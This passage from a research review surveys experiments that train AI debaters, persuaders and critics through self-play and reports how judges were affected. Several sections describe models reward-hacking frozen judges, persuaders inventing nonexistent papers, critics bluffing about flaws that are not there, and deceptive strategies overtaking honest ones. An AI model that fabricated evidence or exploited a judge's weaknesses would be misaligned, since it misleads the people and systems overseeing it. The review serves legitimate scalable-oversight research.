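The practised lawyer agents gained 12.1 points and nearly matched a larger model. Agents that only looked up cases gained almost half as much. The two versions differed by eight questions, and if their scores were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten. Professional lawyers' preferences make a real advantage more likely: when they compared arguments from 40 cases, they preferred the practised agents' professional knowledge to that of the case-search version 70% of the time.

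Much of the benefit came within the first 500 cases. In the same kind of comparison, agents with 1,000 cases won on professional knowledge 80% of the time against agents with 200, but only 52.5% of the time against agents with 500. This is consistent with the notes mainly building up a supply of common laws and case types.

Chen and colleagues removed each store in turn and found that all three helped, but these tests can't separate the opponent's contribution from the lawyer's own. The store of debating experience combines lessons from both sides' performances, and the other two stores also draw on everything said in the trial.

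The opponent was also a copy of the same model, so the lawyer could probably have written many of the opponent's arguments if it had been on the other side. The lawyer's notes are more about law and courtroom tactics than about any particular opponent. This makes them easier to reuse than the notes that Schipper and colleagues' Minecraft agents kept on the other team's habits, but less of an opponent model.

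### Learning from graded drafts

*ASP2LJ* (2025) adds a grader, GPT-4o, which also invents the legal cases from randomly chosen Chinese statutes. Two lawyer agents, both using the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, argue each case over three rounds. When a lawyer writes a statement, GPT-4o gives it up to 5 points each for use of law, logic and depth of analysis, and suggests improvements. The lawyer uses this feedback to revise the statement, making three attempts in all, and the highest-scoring attempt goes before the court.

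The trainer then pairs the best and worst attempts and adjusts the model's weights so that it is more likely to write the best one and less likely to write the worst. A judge agent reads the trained lawyers' arguments, looks up laws and similar cases, and predicts the outcome of real cases.

An ablation on 120 rare cases measures the effect of having arguments separately from the effect of training the lawyers. The scores for statutes and civil judgments run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of correct items the judge found with the share of its answers that were correct.

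| What the judge could read | Relevant statutes | Civil judgment | Correct criminal charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No courtroom arguments | 0.110 | 0.148 | 79.8% |
| Arguments from untrained lawyers | 0.114 | 0.156 | 82.3% |
| Arguments from trained lawyers | 0.127 | 0.167 | 85.0% |

Training the lawyers improved every measure slightly. Only some of the 120 cases are criminal, so the 2.7-point gain in charges amounts to three cases at most. More training didn't reliably help. The lawyers' argument scores fell in the third round, though they stayed above the untrained model's.

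The opponent plays a small part in the learning, even though the method is called "adversarial self-play". It supplies a statement to answer, but GPT-4o picks the better draft and explains how to improve it. A lawyer answering a fixed written plea could receive the same kind of feedback. The improvement may therefore come largely from a weaker model learning from a stronger one, as in ordinary imitation.

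### The missing control

None of ToMAP, AgentCourt and ASP2LJ compares its agent with an identical one that gets equal practice but never sees the opponent's arguments. In AgentCourt, this would be a lawyer that writes as many statements about the same 1,000 cases, learns who won and stores as many notes, without reading anything the other lawyer said. If it answered 80 of the 124 questions correctly, as AgentCourt's trained lawyer did, practice and memory would explain the whole gain.

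A further version could show the lawyer an opponent's arguments from unrelated cases. If that worked as well as a real opponent, the benefit would come from reading more legal arguments rather than from having an opponent answer the lawyer's own. Xie and colleagues ran a similar control in hide-and-seek by shuffling expectations.

The same idea would work for the other two systems. Han and colleagues could hide the listener's replies but keep the reward, and the ASP2LJ lawyers could argue against a fixed plea but receive the same feedback. The next section includes a comparison between debaters who see each other's speeches and debaters who don't.

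### Persuading is not refuting

An agent refutes an opponent's argument by showing that a premise is false or that the conclusion doesn't follow, but to persuade a listener it only has to make the listener agree more. Good reasoning can do both, though an agent can also refute without persuading or persuade without refuting.

Hadoux and colleagues' experiment shows that people can remain unconvinced even when a chatbot answers all their objections. The tailored chatbot countered every argument the participant chose in 104 of its 126 dialogues. It won all of these by the rules of the argument graph, but only 56% of the participants moved towards its side, and 38% moved away. Those it didn't persuade may have had reasons that weren't on the menu of arguments, or found the chatbot's replies valid but unimportant.

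Persuasion can also work without a good argument. In early experiments with ToMAP, Han and colleagues found that the persuader sometimes invented evidence, such as nonexistent scientific papers, or claimed that the listener already agreed. These tricks raised its reward, which depends mainly on the listener's ratings and doesn't check whether the evidence is real. The researchers reduced them by changing the prompts and rewards, but acknowledge that these changes are not a fundamental safeguard.

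The results for different listeners are another reason for caution. Reinforcement learning alone tripled the persuader's effect on Llama, from 5.4 to 16.5, but reduced its effect on Phi-4 from 21.5 to 12.9. If the arguments had simply become better reasoned, they should have worked better on both. The persuader probably learned a style instead, one that works better on some models and worse on others.

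One of AgentCourt's examples shows the problem most clearly. In a shipping dispute, a practised lawyer represented the plaintiff against an unpractised one, and the judge awarded $27,509.40 in compensation. When the practised lawyer represented the defendant in the same case, the judge dismissed every claim. The facts were the same both times, so the practised lawyer must have won at least one wrong verdict, although Chen and colleagues present the results as evidence of balanced ability.

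A fairer test of reasoning would use questions with known answers and assign the persuader to the right and wrong sides equally often. If training improves its reasoning, it should become more persuasive mainly when it is right. If its persuasiveness increases equally on both sides, the listener is no more likely to reach the correct answer than before.

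## Does training debaters against each other improve their arguments?

Arnesen, Rein and Michael ran a test close to the fairer one of persuasion described above. They trained some models to debate a copy of themselves and others to persuade a judge without an opponent. The judge became slightly more accurate as the debaters improved, but not as the models without an opponent improved. Rebuttal seems to have contributed little to this difference.

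### Four measures of a good argument

Researchers use at least four measures of argument quality:

- Win rate is how often the judge picks the debater.
- Use of evidence is how much the debater quotes or cites.
- Ratings are scores that people or models give for qualities such as clarity and relevance.
- Judge accuracy is how often the judge reaches the true answer.

These measures can conflict. Suppose the judge of the treasure chest debate can't read the puzzle. Copy B defends 560. It quotes every sentence of the puzzle accurately and writes clearly, but it wrongly subtracts 35 twice. Copy A defends 595, quotes nothing and writes that it has checked the sum. If the judge picks B, then B has won, used more evidence and probably earned better ratings, but the judge has the wrong answer.

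As in self-play on games, a model's win rate against its own copy is always half, so researchers have to match it against other versions to detect progress. Judge accuracy can show progress without those matches, but measuring it requires known answers, and debate is mainly meant to settle questions whose answers nobody knows.

### Debating a story that the judge can't read

Arnesen and colleagues used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories of more than 10,000 tokens. One debater defends the correct answer and the other defends the most tempting wrong one. Both can read the story, but the judge sees only the question, the two answers, and the speeches, including any quotes from the story. Each debater writes an opening speech without seeing the other's, then reads both openings and writes a second speech. The judge then picks a winner and gives its confidence.

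In one debate, two debaters argued about why a family was travelling together. One said that they were missionaries who wanted to colonise new planets, and quoted a character who looked forward to having lots of children there. The other said that they wanted to make money, and quoted the grandfather boasting about a hundred million dollars. Each then accused the other of misreading its own quote.

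The debaters were copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model first trained to imitate transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, fine-tuned on human judges' verdicts. Without this fine-tuning, it agreed with a lone persuader 72% of the time, although the persuader was right only half the time.

Self-play then produced pairs of speeches to compare:

1. Two copies of the model start a debate, and the trainer picks one of them as the learner.
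2. The learner writes two alternative opening speeches, and its opponent writes one.
3. The debate splits into two branches, one for each opening. In each branch the learner writes two alternative second speeches and the opponent writes one, which makes four complete debates.
4. The judge reads all four and gives its confidence in the learner's answer.
5. A second speech gets the confidence from its own debate as its score. An opening gets the average from the two debates that followed it.

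Suppose the judge's confidence is 0.8 and 0.6 after opening X, and 0.5 and 0.3 after opening Y. Each opening scores the average, so X gets 0.7 and Y gets 0.4. The trainer gets three pairs from this one debate: the two openings, the two second speeches after X, and the two second speeches after Y.

The training method is a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model to favour the better of two texts. Ordinary DPO treats the better text as simply preferred, whether it was slightly or vastly better. Arnesen and colleagues instead set a target that depends on the difference in scores:

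*P*(X preferred to Y) = *σ*(7 × (0.7 − 0.4)) = 0.89

Here *σ*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. For the second speeches, which differ by 0.2, the target is 0.80. Training moves the model's own preference towards this target, where the model's preference is

*P*_model(X preferred to Y) = *σ*(0.5 × [log(*π*(X) / *π*₀(X)) − log(*π*(Y) / *π*₀(Y))])

*π* is the probability that the current model assigns to a speech, and *π*₀ is the probability it assigned before this stage of training. To reach a target of 0.89, the model has to make X about 67 times more likely relative to Y than at the start. For a target of 0.80, the factor is only about 16, so small differences in the judge's confidence have much less influence. In a preliminary comparison, models trained on graded preferences beat one trained with ordinary DPO.

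The researchers ran two rounds of this, each adding 7,512 pairs from 1,252 questions. Training never used the correct answers, so any gain in judge accuracy was a by-product of learning to win.

### Consultants as a comparison

A consultant starts from the same Llama model and trains with the same method, but has no opponent. It has to defend the correct answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. A judge who always believed it would therefore be right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

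Arnesen and colleagues tested consultants in three ways to separate the effect of hearing both sides from the effect of debate. The accuracies below are averages over different stages of training.

| What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each side, in separate sessions whose results are averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each side, with both sets of speeches shown together | 75% |
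| A debate | 77% |

On 433 test questions, training raised the debaters' win rate against other versions from 31% to 67% and the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training also raised how often the judge believed the consultants, from 36% to 50%, but the judge was no better at telling when they were right.

The two kinds of training also changed how the models argued. The fully trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than they had before self-play. The consultants quoted 70% fewer, though this drop was barely significant, and 98% of what the trained consultant quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first. The debaters probably learned to quote more because an unsupported claim looks weaker next to a well-supported one, whereas the consultant's judge had no opposing argument for comparison. More quotes don't guarantee a better argument, however, because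 the quotes may be weak evidence, as the wish for many children is for the claim that the family were missionaries.

The debaters' skills also carried over to a new judge better than the consultants' did. When GPT-4o, with no special training, judged the same models, the debaters' win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98. The correlation for consultants was 0.51. This suggests that the consultants had partly learned what works on one judge, much as Han and colleagues' persuader did with its training listener. The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because the consultants' win rates varied less during training and a narrow range tends to lower a correlation. Both judges were OpenAI models, so the result doesn't show that the debaters would convince people.

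### Little sign that rebuttal helped

Accuracy is 9 points higher with a debate than with a single consultant. Hearing both sides accounts for 4 of these points, and reading them together accounts for another 3. All the other differences, including rebuttal and how the models were trained, account for the remaining 2.

Another experiment suggests that training matters. Arnesen and colleagues trained new debaters and consultants to give only one speech each. Neither debater could reply to the other, yet the judge was as accurate as in two-turn debates. In this format, a debate looks the same to the judge as two consultants shown together, so only the models' training differs. In the second half of training, the judge was still more accurate with the debaters, and the difference was statistically significant against every version of the consultant except the last. Competition therefore helped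 even though the opponent only gave the judge a rival speech to compare and never replied.

The debaters may have been poor at refuting, or the judge may have ignored good refutations. Something in the full debate may help with harder questions. On questions where the model itself would have chosen to defend the correct answer, debate and paired consultants were about equal, at 82.5% and 82.2%. On the rest, debate was ahead by 65.7% to 62.0%. But this comparison also can't separate the effect of rebuttal from the effect of the difference in training.

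Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found little benefit from longer exchanges. One model wrote a solution to a programming or visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of debater and judge, raising a combined score for recognising right and wrong solutions by 7 to 16 points. In those three pairings, removing all replies after the critic's first response left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged.

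When the critic disagrees, its first message is already a refutation, because it responds to a specific solution. This experiment therefore shows that a first objection can be valuable, but the replies to it added almost nothing. It also shows that the objection requires a critic who is better than the judge at classifying solutions. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better, and the judge became less careful. For one pair of models, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with a critic.

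In Irving and colleagues' theoretical argument, debate becomes more powerful with each further exchange. Neither experiment showed such a gain, although Arnesen and colleagues used a small debater and Elasky and colleagues didn't train their models to debate. A better debater might make rebuttals that the judge has to consider to reach the right answer.

### Selecting for persuasion or for truth

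If competition improves arguments, rewarding debaters for winning might work better than rewarding them for helping the judge. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, compared the two on QuALITY stories. They kept the model's weights fixed and evolved its prompts, starting with 35 in seven styles, such as rationality, authority and emotional appeal. In each of 20 generations, they tested the prompts in debates, dropped the lower-ranked half, and had a language model write variations on the rest. One version ranked prompts by the debates they won, and the other ranked pairs of prompts by how often they led the judge to the right answer.

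Accuracy usually falls when a method moves from its training questions to new ones. Selecting for persuasion made this drop up to 13.94% smaller, with accuracy on new questions at least as high. In one run, prompts that won more debates also led to more accurate judgments (correlation 0.892). But that run used only ten questions, and one of the seven styles was deliberately inept. Including prompts that did badly on both measures probably made the correlation higher than it would be among serious competitors.

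In an example run, rational strategies led for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. More persuasive arguments may therefore be more truthful only until debaters find tricks that work on the judge. The same problem arises when debaters are trained with reinforcement learning in mathematics, which the next section covers.

### Arguing against a prior belief

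Win rates and ratings can also conflict. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate questions without a known answer, mostly moral dilemmas. To find out what each model believed, they asked every question five times and then reworded it. They kept the 145 questions on which all four models were consistent. For example, the models consistently favoured the law when keeping a promise meant breaking it.

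All four models won more often when they argued for what they believed. But when GPT-5 compared arguments from the same model, without knowing which side the model favoured, it rated the arguments against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also contained more evidence and more attacks on the other side.

Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as it can in people. A simpler explanation is that an unpopular position needs more defending. They also take the win rates as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, but the judge's own views could also explain those rates. In debates where both sides spoke simultaneously, the judge gave the same answer to a question 84.5% of the time, regardless of which models were arguing. If the judge usually shared the debaters' beliefs, debaters would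 win more often when arguing for what they believed, even with weaker arguments.

The format also affected the win rate. When one debater could read the other's latest argument before speaking, it won significantly more than half of the debates in five of the six model pairings. This debater had an extra chance to reply and the last word, and either advantage could help it win without making the judge more accurate.

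### Persuasion without comprehension

A debater might also persuade people without being able to explain how the argument works. De Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, collected 51 debates, 38 between a person and a model and 13 between two models. Some of the models followed formal rules for debate, such as when to challenge a claim or concede. Among people who debated a model with these rules, 11% said they had changed their minds, compared with 3% for ordinary ChatGPT.

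Fifteen other people listened to audio versions of the debates. The five who didn't know AI was involved reported changing their position 62% of the time, compared with about 34% for the ten who knew or had been warned. With groups this small, a few easily persuaded listeners could account for much of the difference.

To test comprehension, de Wynter and Yuan asked five professional annotators and four language models to identify each argument in the transcripts and judge whether it gave reasons, whether those reasons were relevant and whether it had dealt with any counterarguments. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the annotators agreed with each other at 0.86. The models agreed with the annotators at no more than 0.6 on any question, and no model averaged more than 0.3. The models were also less consistent, choosing the side whose arguments they had given the most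 points as the winner in 55% of cases, compared with 73% for people.

De Wynter and Yuan conclude that models can debate persuasively without understanding the debate. Their results show a gap between these two abilities, but not within a single model, because they deliberately used different models for debating and for analysis. Asking a model about the structure of a debate it had just won would be a more direct test. Another limitation is that the annotators had helped refine the instructions in a trial round, which may have raised their agreement.

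Even the professional annotators agreed much less about who had won, at 0.41. People can therefore largely agree on which arguments give relevant reasons but disagree about which side was more convincing, which is a good reason not to use the winner as a measure of argument quality.

### Where human and model ratings disagree

Most of these experiments use a model as the judge or rater. How far its ratings can replace human ones depends on what it is rating. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings by 23 models with human ratings of 631 debate speeches, each scored by 15 people. Strong models ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores, especially to older machine-written speeches. One model gave speeches by GPT-2 about 1.5 out of 5, nearly two points less than people did. Five of the best model judges also rated new speeches by GPT-4.1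 above those of human experts, but the study had no human ratings to check this against.

Model judges can agree well with people on a narrower task. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people compared arguments about a ban on single-use plastics, and GPT-5-mini agreed with the majority 72.0% of the time. This result covers only one topic and one judge, and people may agree with a model about which argument sounds stronger while both overlook a factual error.

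Using several model judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In a debate described by Miyaguchi and Johnston (2026) in *DS@GT ARC at Touché*, a user argued that the Earth isn't flat, and the system, which was supposed to disagree, gave more evidence that the Earth is round. The competition's official annotators failed this reply on all four criteria, including relevance and accuracy, but six leading models all passed it. On average, the models rated all six of the researchers' own debating systems above a simple baseline, while the official annotations placed four of them below it. Ratings from models by the same company were especially similar, so six favourable ratings may represent far fewer independent assessments.

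Ratings of single speeches can also miss qualities of the whole debate. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by people and by five models on 195 questions from the *New York Times*. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. Automatic evaluators of human preference gave higher scores to both the common arguments and the models' essays. Training debaters on such ratings could make their arguments even more alike, leaving them little practice against unusual objections.

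Human raters can strongly prefer a debating system that was not trained through self-play. In Li, Wang and colleagues' *R-Debater* (2026), a language model retrieves passages from 1,000 earlier competitive debates, looks for logical gaps in the opponent's case, and revises its speech until a second model approves it. Twenty experienced debaters preferred its speeches to those of three other systems 76.32% of the time, and chose the same model without these additions only 7.89% of the time. The reported percentages would fit a total of just 38 choices, 29 of them for R-Debater, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the preference is strong.

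The best recent evidence on human judges also comes from models with no debate training. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people for experiments on little-known scientific and technical topics. About half began with a false belief about the general topic. After people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When people talked to a single consultant instead, their accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

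The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its rise may be a return to that level. The two groups' final scores also differ by less than their changes do. With about 90 people in one group and 80 in the other, chance alone would produce a gap of 9 points or more about one time in four. But in another part of the study, people's accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read a debate, which makes a real benefit more likely.

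Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of model judges on the same topics. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma 3, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the larger models already knew many of the answers, so they had less to gain than people did. The researchers also brought models' starting accuracy close to 50% by instructing them to begin with a true or false belief. After debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose to 60.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at about 51%. Prior knowledge therefore can't be the whole explanation, though a model told to hold a false belief may not respond to arguments as a person who really holds it would.

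## When debaters learn the judge's weaknesses

Debaters are rewarded for winning the judge's verdict, so training reinforces whatever persuades the judge, whether or not it is true. A Go program has no such judge to mislead, because the rules determine the score. Either debater can exploit the judge's errors, by sounding sure of a wrong answer or by inventing faults in a right one. Self-play alone doesn't correct this, since both copies face the same judge. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that systematic judge errors can let a dishonest debater win. How often this happens in practice depends on how quickly debaters learn to exploit the errors during training, and on whether an opponent exposes those errors or only causes new ones.

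### Fooling a judge without an opponent

In reward hacking, the measured reward rises through errors in the measurement while the intended performance stalls or falls. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a condition for when this starts. Let *p* be the share of answers that the judge accepts and *q* the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of answers that are both accepted and correct is then *p*(1 − *q*), and for small changes it falls when

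*p* × (increase in *q*) > (1 − *q*) × (increase in *p*)

Suppose the judge at first accepts two-thirds of answers, and 30% of those are wrong. Then 47% of all answers are both accepted and correct. If the acceptance rate rises to 80% but 45% of accepted answers are now wrong, that share falls to 44%. The model has become worse even though its reward, the acceptance rate, has risen by 13 points.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, observed small models learning to exploit their judges' weaknesses while training on grade-school word problems. The judges saw each solution but not the correct answer, and their weights never changed. In 12 combinations of model and judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 points, while the judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the smallest model's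 acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91% while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. A 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a solution in which the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

Wang also trained the models with rewards based on the correct answers instead of the judge. The larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, then gained 5.4 points, so the judge had limited its improvement. The smaller model showed no clear gain with either reward.

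### The DeepMind experiment

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether a critic can prevent this. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the reward. They trained one model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class as both solver and critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with frozen weights. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the problems correctly. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

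The problems resemble those of AIME, the American school contest. Half were for training and half for validation. Each debate works like this:

1. The solver reasons privately, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons privately, and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times, and if it accepts the answer six times, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
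4. The trainer updates the shared weights. About half of each batch trains the model to solve and the other half trains it to criticise.

The trainer never uses the correct answers, which serve only to measure progress. Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two single-player methods, one that trains the solver on the judge's verdict without a critic and one that trains it on verifiable rewards.

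In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that only the solver's first answer matters after training. They then discard the critic, and accept that it may lie during training as long as the solver's answers improve.

### Measuring the judge

To see whether the judge was still doing its job, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It compares the judge's verdicts with the correct ones:

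MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

*TP* is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, and *FN* is the number it rejects. *FP* is the number of wrong solutions it accepts, and *TN* is the number it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

These invented figures show what happens when a judge reads 100 solutions, 70 of them correct:

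| Judge | *TP* | *FN* | *FP* | *TN* | Share of verdicts that are right | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 80% | 0.52 |
| After the solver learns to fool it | 68 | 2 | 27 | 3 | 71% | 0.15 |
| After the critic learns to fool it | 10 | 60 | 1 | 29 | 39% | 0.16 |

In the second row, the judge accepts nearly every solution, and 71% of its verdicts are right only because most of the solutions are correct. Its low MCC shows that the judge can hardly tell good solutions from bad ones any more. MCC also falls when the critic exploits the judge, so it can be used to detect hacking by either side.

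### A small gain that lasts

The highest validation accuracy was 72.63% for the solver alone, 74.74% with debate and 77.30% with verifiable rewards. Debate therefore recovered this share of the gap between the two single-player methods:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%

The 45% is a rough estimate. It pools three training runs of the solver alone and four of debate, but there was only one with verifiable rewards. If the true peak for verifiable rewards were 75.85%, the lower end of its 95% interval, debate would have recovered about two-thirds of the gap. Kenton and colleagues also calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak of the two judge-based methods. They acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

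The stability of accuracy matters more than the 2 points. Kenton and colleagues could find each peak only because they had the correct answers. Someone training on tasks without known answers would see only the reward. With the solver alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, so they couldn't tell when to stop. With debate, accuracy levelled off near its peak and the judge's MCC stayed steady for much longer, so a trainer who stopped far too late would lose little. Debate did take longer to reach its peak, partly because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable.

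By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the lone solver's solutions contained text meant to influence the verdict rather than solve the problem. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, although its weights hadn't changed. One problem was to count the orders in which a secretary might type the letters that remain after lunch. The correct answer is 704, but the solver overlooked most of the possibilities, answered 128 and filled much of its solution with assurances that the argument was sound. The judge repeated the faulty argument and accepted it.

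Such solutions were riskier with a critic present. In one debate, the solver had to find the smallest value of an expression and answered about 15.86. The critic correctly objected that the expression can't get that low if its variables are positive real numbers (the true minimum is about 15.97), and the judge rejected the solution.

The tricks also transferred to new problems more easily than the mathematics did. With verifiable rewards, the model scored much higher on its training problems than on the validation problems, but this gap was much smaller with a judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge makes similar errors on every problem, while a mathematical skill helps with only some problems. A few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could therefore affect a model's behaviour on many others.

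In self-play, the win rate against a current copy reveals little about progress, so the researchers also matched each solver and critic with slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. The solver improved for about the first 40% of training and the critic for about the first 25%, with no clear sign of cycling. But the versions were only 5% of the training run apart, so this comparison might miss a slow cycle.

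### Stopping the critic from winning everything

These results depend on the word limit. In preliminary runs without one, the critiques kept getting longer, and the critic eventually won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed. If the critic wins whatever the solver writes, right and wrong solutions earn the same reward, so the solver can't learn from it.

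The critic has an advantage because it can adapt its critique to a solution it has already read. Limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer was enough to restore the balance, though at 150 the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. But the limit also restricts good criticism. A subtle error in a long proof may take more than 150 words to explain, and without that explanation the judge may accept the proof. Kenton and colleagues think that without some restriction on the players, hacking the judge is the default outcome of debate training with current models.

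Instructing the critic did not work as a substitute for the limit. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and another told it to make the strongest case against every solution. With either prompt, the critic ended up rarely conceding, and it complained about ambiguous wording when it found no real flaw. The reward also overrode instructions to the solver, with a better result. When the prompt told the solver to give convincing wrong answers, training brought its peak accuracy back to about the usual level, presumably because solving the problem was an easier way to win. Kenton and colleagues say this is a mild test, because a prompt is much easier to override than a habit the model has learned.

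Other ways of helping the judge did worse. The solver hacked the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions than when it saw only one. Asking the solver to write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, perhaps because the format distracted from the mathematics. In preliminary runs, debates that allowed draws or used a critic with fixed weights did no better than the solver alone.

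*RLAC* (2025) balances the two roles differently. The critic names a specific test that the solution is likely to fail, and an external validator runs it. The critic is rewarded only if the solution fails, so an invented fault earns nothing, however long or emphatic the critique is. This method needs no word limit, but it works only where something more reliable than the judge can check the critic's claim. A test case could do this for a program, but few claims in an essay or a moral argument can be checked in a similar way.

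### Weaker judges and an extra reply

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. Without a critique, the solver now hacked the judge very quickly. Adding a critique slowed the hacking, and letting the solver reply to the critique slowed it further. Accuracy was lowest with the solver alone, higher with a critique, and highest with both a critique and a reply. With both, accuracy under the weakened judge was nearly the same as under the standard judge with only a critique.

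This is the clearest sign so far that a rebuttal can help. With the standard judge, the extra reply made no difference, which agrees with what Arnesen and colleagues and Elasky and colleagues found. The solver's defence may matter only when the judge can't check the solution itself and has to rely on the exchange. The critic often bluffed about faults that didn't exist, and the solver answered with accusations and capital letters. Even so, the judge's comments focused more on the mathematics than they did without the reply.

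Kenton and colleagues say that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it is judging. Wang's results raise the possibility that the judge's own ability matters more than the gap. If the gap mattered more, a judge with 6.3 times as many parameters as the model should be harder to fool than one with 4.9 times as many. But in Wang's experiment the first judge, with 3 billion parameters, was fooled 3.5 times sooner than the second, with 7 billion. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training also ended up less deeply fooled. Still, Wang tested only 12 combinations of judge and model, too few to separate the two explanations. In all but one, the judge was at least as large as the model, so the experiment hardly tested the weaker judges that concern Kenton and colleagues.

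Several judges might be harder to fool than one if they have different weaknesses. Carro and colleagues tried panels of three to seven judges on their scientific topics, without training the debaters. Weighting votes by confidence raised the accuracy of human panels from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no way of combining model judges improved accuracy significantly, perhaps because similar models make similar errors.

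### Rewarding the critic for the truth

In debate training, the critic earns more whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. Kenton and colleagues removed this incentive by using the correct answers to set the reward. They froze the solver and trained two critics. The first only had to say whether each solution was correct, and learned to do this reasonably well. The second had to persuade the frozen judge to reach the right verdict, and improved only slowly.

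The model could therefore recognise many wrong solutions, but it had difficulty getting the judge to agree. The judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or the critic's arguments may have changed them too rarely. Either problem would limit how much debate can achieve, since a critic that correctly identifies an error but can't convince the judge has little influence on the solver's reward. This also gives a critic rewarded for rejections more incentive to use tricks, if the judge responds more readily to emphasis than to a correct explanation.

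### Why similar experiments disagree

Wells and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result from a similar experiment at about the same time. They also trained one model as both solver and critic on mathematics, with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with harsh, unfounded criticism, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

A solver can improve even while its judge gets worse. In the last row of the table above, the judge accepts only 14% of correct solutions but just 3% of wrong ones, so training still favours correct answers. A critic's hacking therefore harms the solver less than the solver's own hacking does, until the critic wins every time.

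Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to task difficulty. Wells and colleagues used a model that could already solve most of its problems, and they had to limit its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. Simple arithmetic supports this explanation. A critic has more to gain from inventing faults as the solver improves, because fewer solutions contain real ones. If 90% of solutions are correct, a critic can win at most 10% of debates honestly and the rest only by misleading the judge. If 70% are correct, it can win up to 30% honestly.

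But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because DeepMind's critic also took over on hard problems when it had no word limit. Wells and colleagues allowed much longer critiques, and in the version where they saw the worst exploitation, the critic also spoke last. Length and turn order may matter as much as difficulty. Their published curves also come from a single random seed, so small differences between methods are unreliable.

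Gould and colleagues (2026), at the research group Arcadia Alignment, questioned whether the critic needs training at all. They imitated training by selecting from a model's outputs. For each problem, the model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker judge scored every solution paired with each of its critiques. They used the most damaging of ten critiques to represent a better-trained critic, and the solution that held up best to represent a better-trained solver.

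On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy while the solver's win rate rose. Adding a critique reversed this. But choosing the best of ten critiques instead of a random one made almost no difference to accuracy on programming problems, visual puzzles or formal proofs. A rebuttal helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on the proofs, where giving the solver more time to think worked better.

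DeepMind's fixed critics, by contrast, did no better than no critic. Both findings can be right, because selecting among 50 solutions doesn't let a solver reuse a trick on the next problem. Over a long training run, however, a solver can learn what a fixed critic always misses, just as a game-playing model learns to exploit a fixed opponent. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limitation and notes that its main test used only 28 problems, too few to detect a small benefit.

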